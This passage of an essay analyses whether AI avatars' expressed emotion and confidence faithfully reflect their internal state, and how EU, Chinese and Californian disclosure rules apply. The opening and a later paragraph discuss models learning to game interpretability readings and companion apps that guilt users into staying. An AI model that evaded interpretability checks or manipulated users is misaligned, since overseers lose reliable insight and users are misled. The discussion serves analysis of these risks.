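If developers train a model to produce better readings, it may learn to produce them without changing the state the gauge was meant to measure. *AI Deception* lists evasion of interpretability tools among the field's major unsolved problems. Training can also change readings and behaviour together. In an experiment reported with the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, and "honest"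 and "integrity" appeared in the lens readings. Removing the corresponding representations largely undid the improvement. But the researchers had trained the model's answers to the interruptions, not the readings.

Even an accurate gauge may mislead people if it takes the form of a face. Broekens and Chetouani point out that users who see a robot express fear will probably assume it is going to do something about the danger. But the software may only be displaying a predicted error, which has no effect on what the robot does next. A bar labelled "predicted error" would be less likely to mislead users in this way, but few of them would know what it meant.

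Users can also misread numbers. A user could easily take TalkTuner's "80% male" as the chatbot's own considered opinion, when the percentage comes from TalkTuner's probes. One participant found it "very reassuring" that the chatbot seemed to form impressions of people as humans do.

A caller can't see a dial and might take a hesitant voice as a sign of reluctance or a bad connection rather than doubt, so the assistant could state the measurement in its ordinary voice: "There's about a 55% chance that eight hours is right, so please check the label." This tells the caller which part of the advice is doubtful, and the figure would stay the same if the voice changed. The company could check past calls to see whether about 55 of every 100 answers given with that figure were right.

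## Disclosure laws for talking machines

The laws written for talking machines in the European Union, China and California mainly require companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. China and California also try to protect people who become attached to companion chatbots. A company could have its assistant tell a caller that it is only 55% sure of a dose, but these laws don't require it.

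### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them professionally. If a hotel greets guests with a Google avatar, Google is the provider and the hotel is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the official text, contains four transparency duties.

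| Paragraph | Who must comply | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider | Inform people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 | Provider | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems |
| 3 | Deployer | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them into categories from biometric data | 2 August 2026 |
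| 4 | Deployer | Label deepfakes, and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

The December date comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The delay applies only to the marking duty. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that it covers only systems on the market before 2 August. Google's Live Avatar launched in September, so it probably doesn't qualify.

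The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties in detail, though they don't bind the courts. A voice assistant can comply with the first duty by announcing at the start that it is an AI. Neither a distinctive tone nor a line in the terms and conditions is enough by itself. One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or companions that users may become attached to. It also expects a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

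Companies can skip the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Some research is also exempt, and the Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell a talking AI from a human. Tavus's test of Griffin, in which the company told participants they would meet another participant, looks similar. But the exemption covers only systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, and Tavus intends to sell Griffin.

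The marking duty may not cover all live avatars. The Commission would exempt live content that nobody records or passes on, if marking isn't technically feasible and people know the content is artificial. Google already watermarks its live avatars, so other companies may find it hard to argue that marking isn't feasible. A model's chain of thought doesn't need a mark, because the Commission treats it as an intermediate step.

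The Commission interprets "deepfake" more broadly than usual, to include realistic people who could plausibly exist. An avatar that isn't modelled on a real person can therefore count if it falsely appears authentic, even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. An advertisement in which mice argue about cheese doesn't count, because nobody would think it was real.

If an avatar infers a caller's mood from their face, the third duty requires the company that uses the avatar to tell the caller about this. Article 50 has no equivalent duty for the mood the avatar displays.

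A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they mark and label content properly. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Companies that don't sign may get more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The code doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, so providers choose their own way to do that.

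National authorities do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### Article 5 and manipulation

A system that complies with Article 50 can still be illegal under Article 5, which has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. One ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if they materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

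Another ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to harmfully distort their behaviour. Neither ban requires an avatar's expression to match the AI's internal state.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's measures, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to fewer products. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuous emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the official text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They do not cover an ordinary helpdesk.

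*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by 段, 王 and colleagues at the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes China's rules on humanlike AI services as the country's first to treat inducement by such AI as the central risk. Providers must carry out safety assessments, take steps against addiction and give extra protection to minors and elderly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They must also promptly identify and respond to risks to users.

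Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave the service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. This could matter for the companion apps described earlier, some of which try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. A working exit button might satisfy the article even if the avatar looked hurt when the user pressed it.

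According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), China's December 2025 draft required providers to disclose that the service is an AI, give reminders during use and issue an alert after two hours. The draft also barred providers from making emotional dependence a design goal. Article 10 of the final measures also regulates design, though the details may differ from the draft's. Separate Chinese rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on synthetic voices and faces that could confuse people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata.

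Rules against making users dependent on an AI concern how a display affects the user, not whether it faithfully reflects the AI's internal state. Suppose an AI companion looks sad when the user says goodbye because a "sad" concept is active in its network, and it would look cheerful if that concept were inactive. The expression might be faithful and still make the user feel unable to leave.

### California's SB 243

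California enacted SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for customer service.

If a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, its operator must give clear notice that it isn't. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

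An operator must also have a published protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, the operator must report each year how often it makes these referrals. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In China, regulators can hold providers liable (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*).

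### One confident avatar under three sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a companion app in all three places. Its avatar looks like a real woman, remembers earlier conversations and asks how the user slept. It introduces itself as an AI, a label stays on the screen, and the company watermarks the sound and video. An adult user asks how often to take some tablets. The company's software records a 55% chance that "every eight hours" is right, but the avatar gives that answer with the same steady gaze and brisk voice it uses for every answer.

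| Rule | Has the company complied? | Does the rule cover the false confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, AI notice | Yes, with reminders where needed | No |
| EU, marking | Yes, if it also offers a way to detect the watermark | No |
| EU, deepfake label | Yes | No |
| EU, ban on manipulation | Probably | Only in an extreme case |
| EU, consumer law | Unclear | Possibly, if it affects a purchase |
| China, emotional interaction | Depends on its safeguards for users | Probably not |
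| California, SB 243 | Yes, if it has a suicide protocol | No |

The deepfake rule would add little, because it requires only a label disclosing that AI generated the content, and the avatar already has one. The rule arguably covers a confident face on a doubtful answer, since the Commission says that content can be a deepfake if it falsely appears truthful. The guidelines also mention "human-like representations that may mislead users", but only as an inadequate way of telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

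Article 5 could apply if the company had tested several faces and kept the one that made users follow wrong advice most often. A wrong dose can cause significant harm, and the user might have checked the packet if the avatar had hesitated. A regulator could argue that the company was using a purposefully deceptive technique. The argument would be much weaker if the company had left the avatar on its default expression.

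General consumer law is probably the best route. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading actions and omissions about a product's main characteristics, and the Commission says it applies alongside Article 50. Under the directive, a company's overall presentation can mislead people even when each fact it gives is correct. A court might count a voice and face as part of that presentation, and the recorded 55% would make it harder for the company to claim ignorance.

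However, the directive protects decisions about buying, paying for, keeping or cancelling a product, and deciding when to take a tablet isn't usually one of these. The case would be stronger if the avatar were selling the tablets, or if its confident manner had persuaded the user to renew the subscription. A Californian customer could try a similar argument under the state's general laws against deceptive business practices.

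Regulators and courts have had little time to test these laws. By early October 2026, Article 50 had applied for about two months and SB 243 for nine. In 2025, Italy's regulator fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under data protection law. That case concerned Luka's use of personal data and lack of age checks, not the feelings the chatbot expressed.

### Is disclosure enough?

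The main argument for requiring only disclosure is that outsiders can verify it. An inspector can check an app for the label and run a detector for the watermark without access to the model. A law requiring faithful expressions would have to specify which internal state each expression should match and how to measure it. There is no agreed measure of whether a model is glad. Even probes for deception can give different results when developers word the training instructions differently.

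A legal test based on such measurements could also backfire, because companies would have a reason to train their models to produce good readings. A simple notice avoids this problem and doesn't depend on any view about machine feelings. It would also have helped the people in Tavus's test who never suspected they were talking to a machine. Adding more warnings might help less, because people learn to ignore them, and the Commission warns of this "banner blindness".

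The Commission says the notice should help people avoid relying too much on AI systems and "calibrate their trust". The notice alone isn't enough for this, because it looks the same on an answer with a 99% chance of being right as on one with a 55% chance, so it can't help anyone decide which to believe.

Suppose an avatar gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a label lowers the share of answers that users follow from 90% to 80%, whether the answers are right or wrong. Users then follow two fewer wrong answers (16 instead of 18) and eight fewer right ones (64 instead of 72).

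People also respond to expressions even when they know the source is artificial. The Swedish students could see that Furhat was a robot, yet they agreed with it more often when it seemed certain. In another experiment described earlier, an AI label weakened the effect of sympathetic messages but didn't remove it. Neither study tested the notices that Article 50 requires, so we don't know how much those notices will change what people do.

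I think the argument about measurement is strong for feelings but weaker for confidence, because a regulator could compare an avatar's manner with its accuracy without looking inside the model. It could ask the avatar 1,000 medical questions with known answers and have listeners sort the replies into assured and hesitant ones. If 85% of the assured answers and 50% of the hesitant ones were right, the avatar's manner would be a useful guide to its accuracy. If both figures were 80%, the regulator could require the company to make the delivery neutral or have the avatar state its confidence in words.

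This test would give users information that a label can't, but it wouldn't show that the avatar's manner reflected its internal state, because an avatar could learn to hesitate over difficult topics regardless of how confident it was. The company would have to repeat the test after changing the model or the voice, and keep the questions secret so that nobody could train the avatar on them. That would be too much to ask of every shopping assistant, but it might be reasonable for health and financial advice, where the Commission already expects more than a single notice.
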